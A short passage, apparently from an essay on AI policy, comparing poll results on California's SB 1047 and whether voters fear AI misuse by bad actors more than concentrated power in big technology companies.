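The AIPI and Ball poll tested how voters weigh the two concerns. In the first question, 62% supported SB 1047 even after being told that opponents thought it could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open models. When asked directly which worried them more, 54% chose bad actors using AI and 31% chose concentrated power in big technology companies and closed models. This reverses the order in YouGov's polls, where more people worried about powerful companies than about extinction. However, the AIPI question was about human misuse, which is easier to picture than rogue AI, and it came after several arguments about the bill. Even so, the result suggests that many people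 who worry about powerful companies will accept safety rules that might help those companies, if the rules seem likely to stop an attack.
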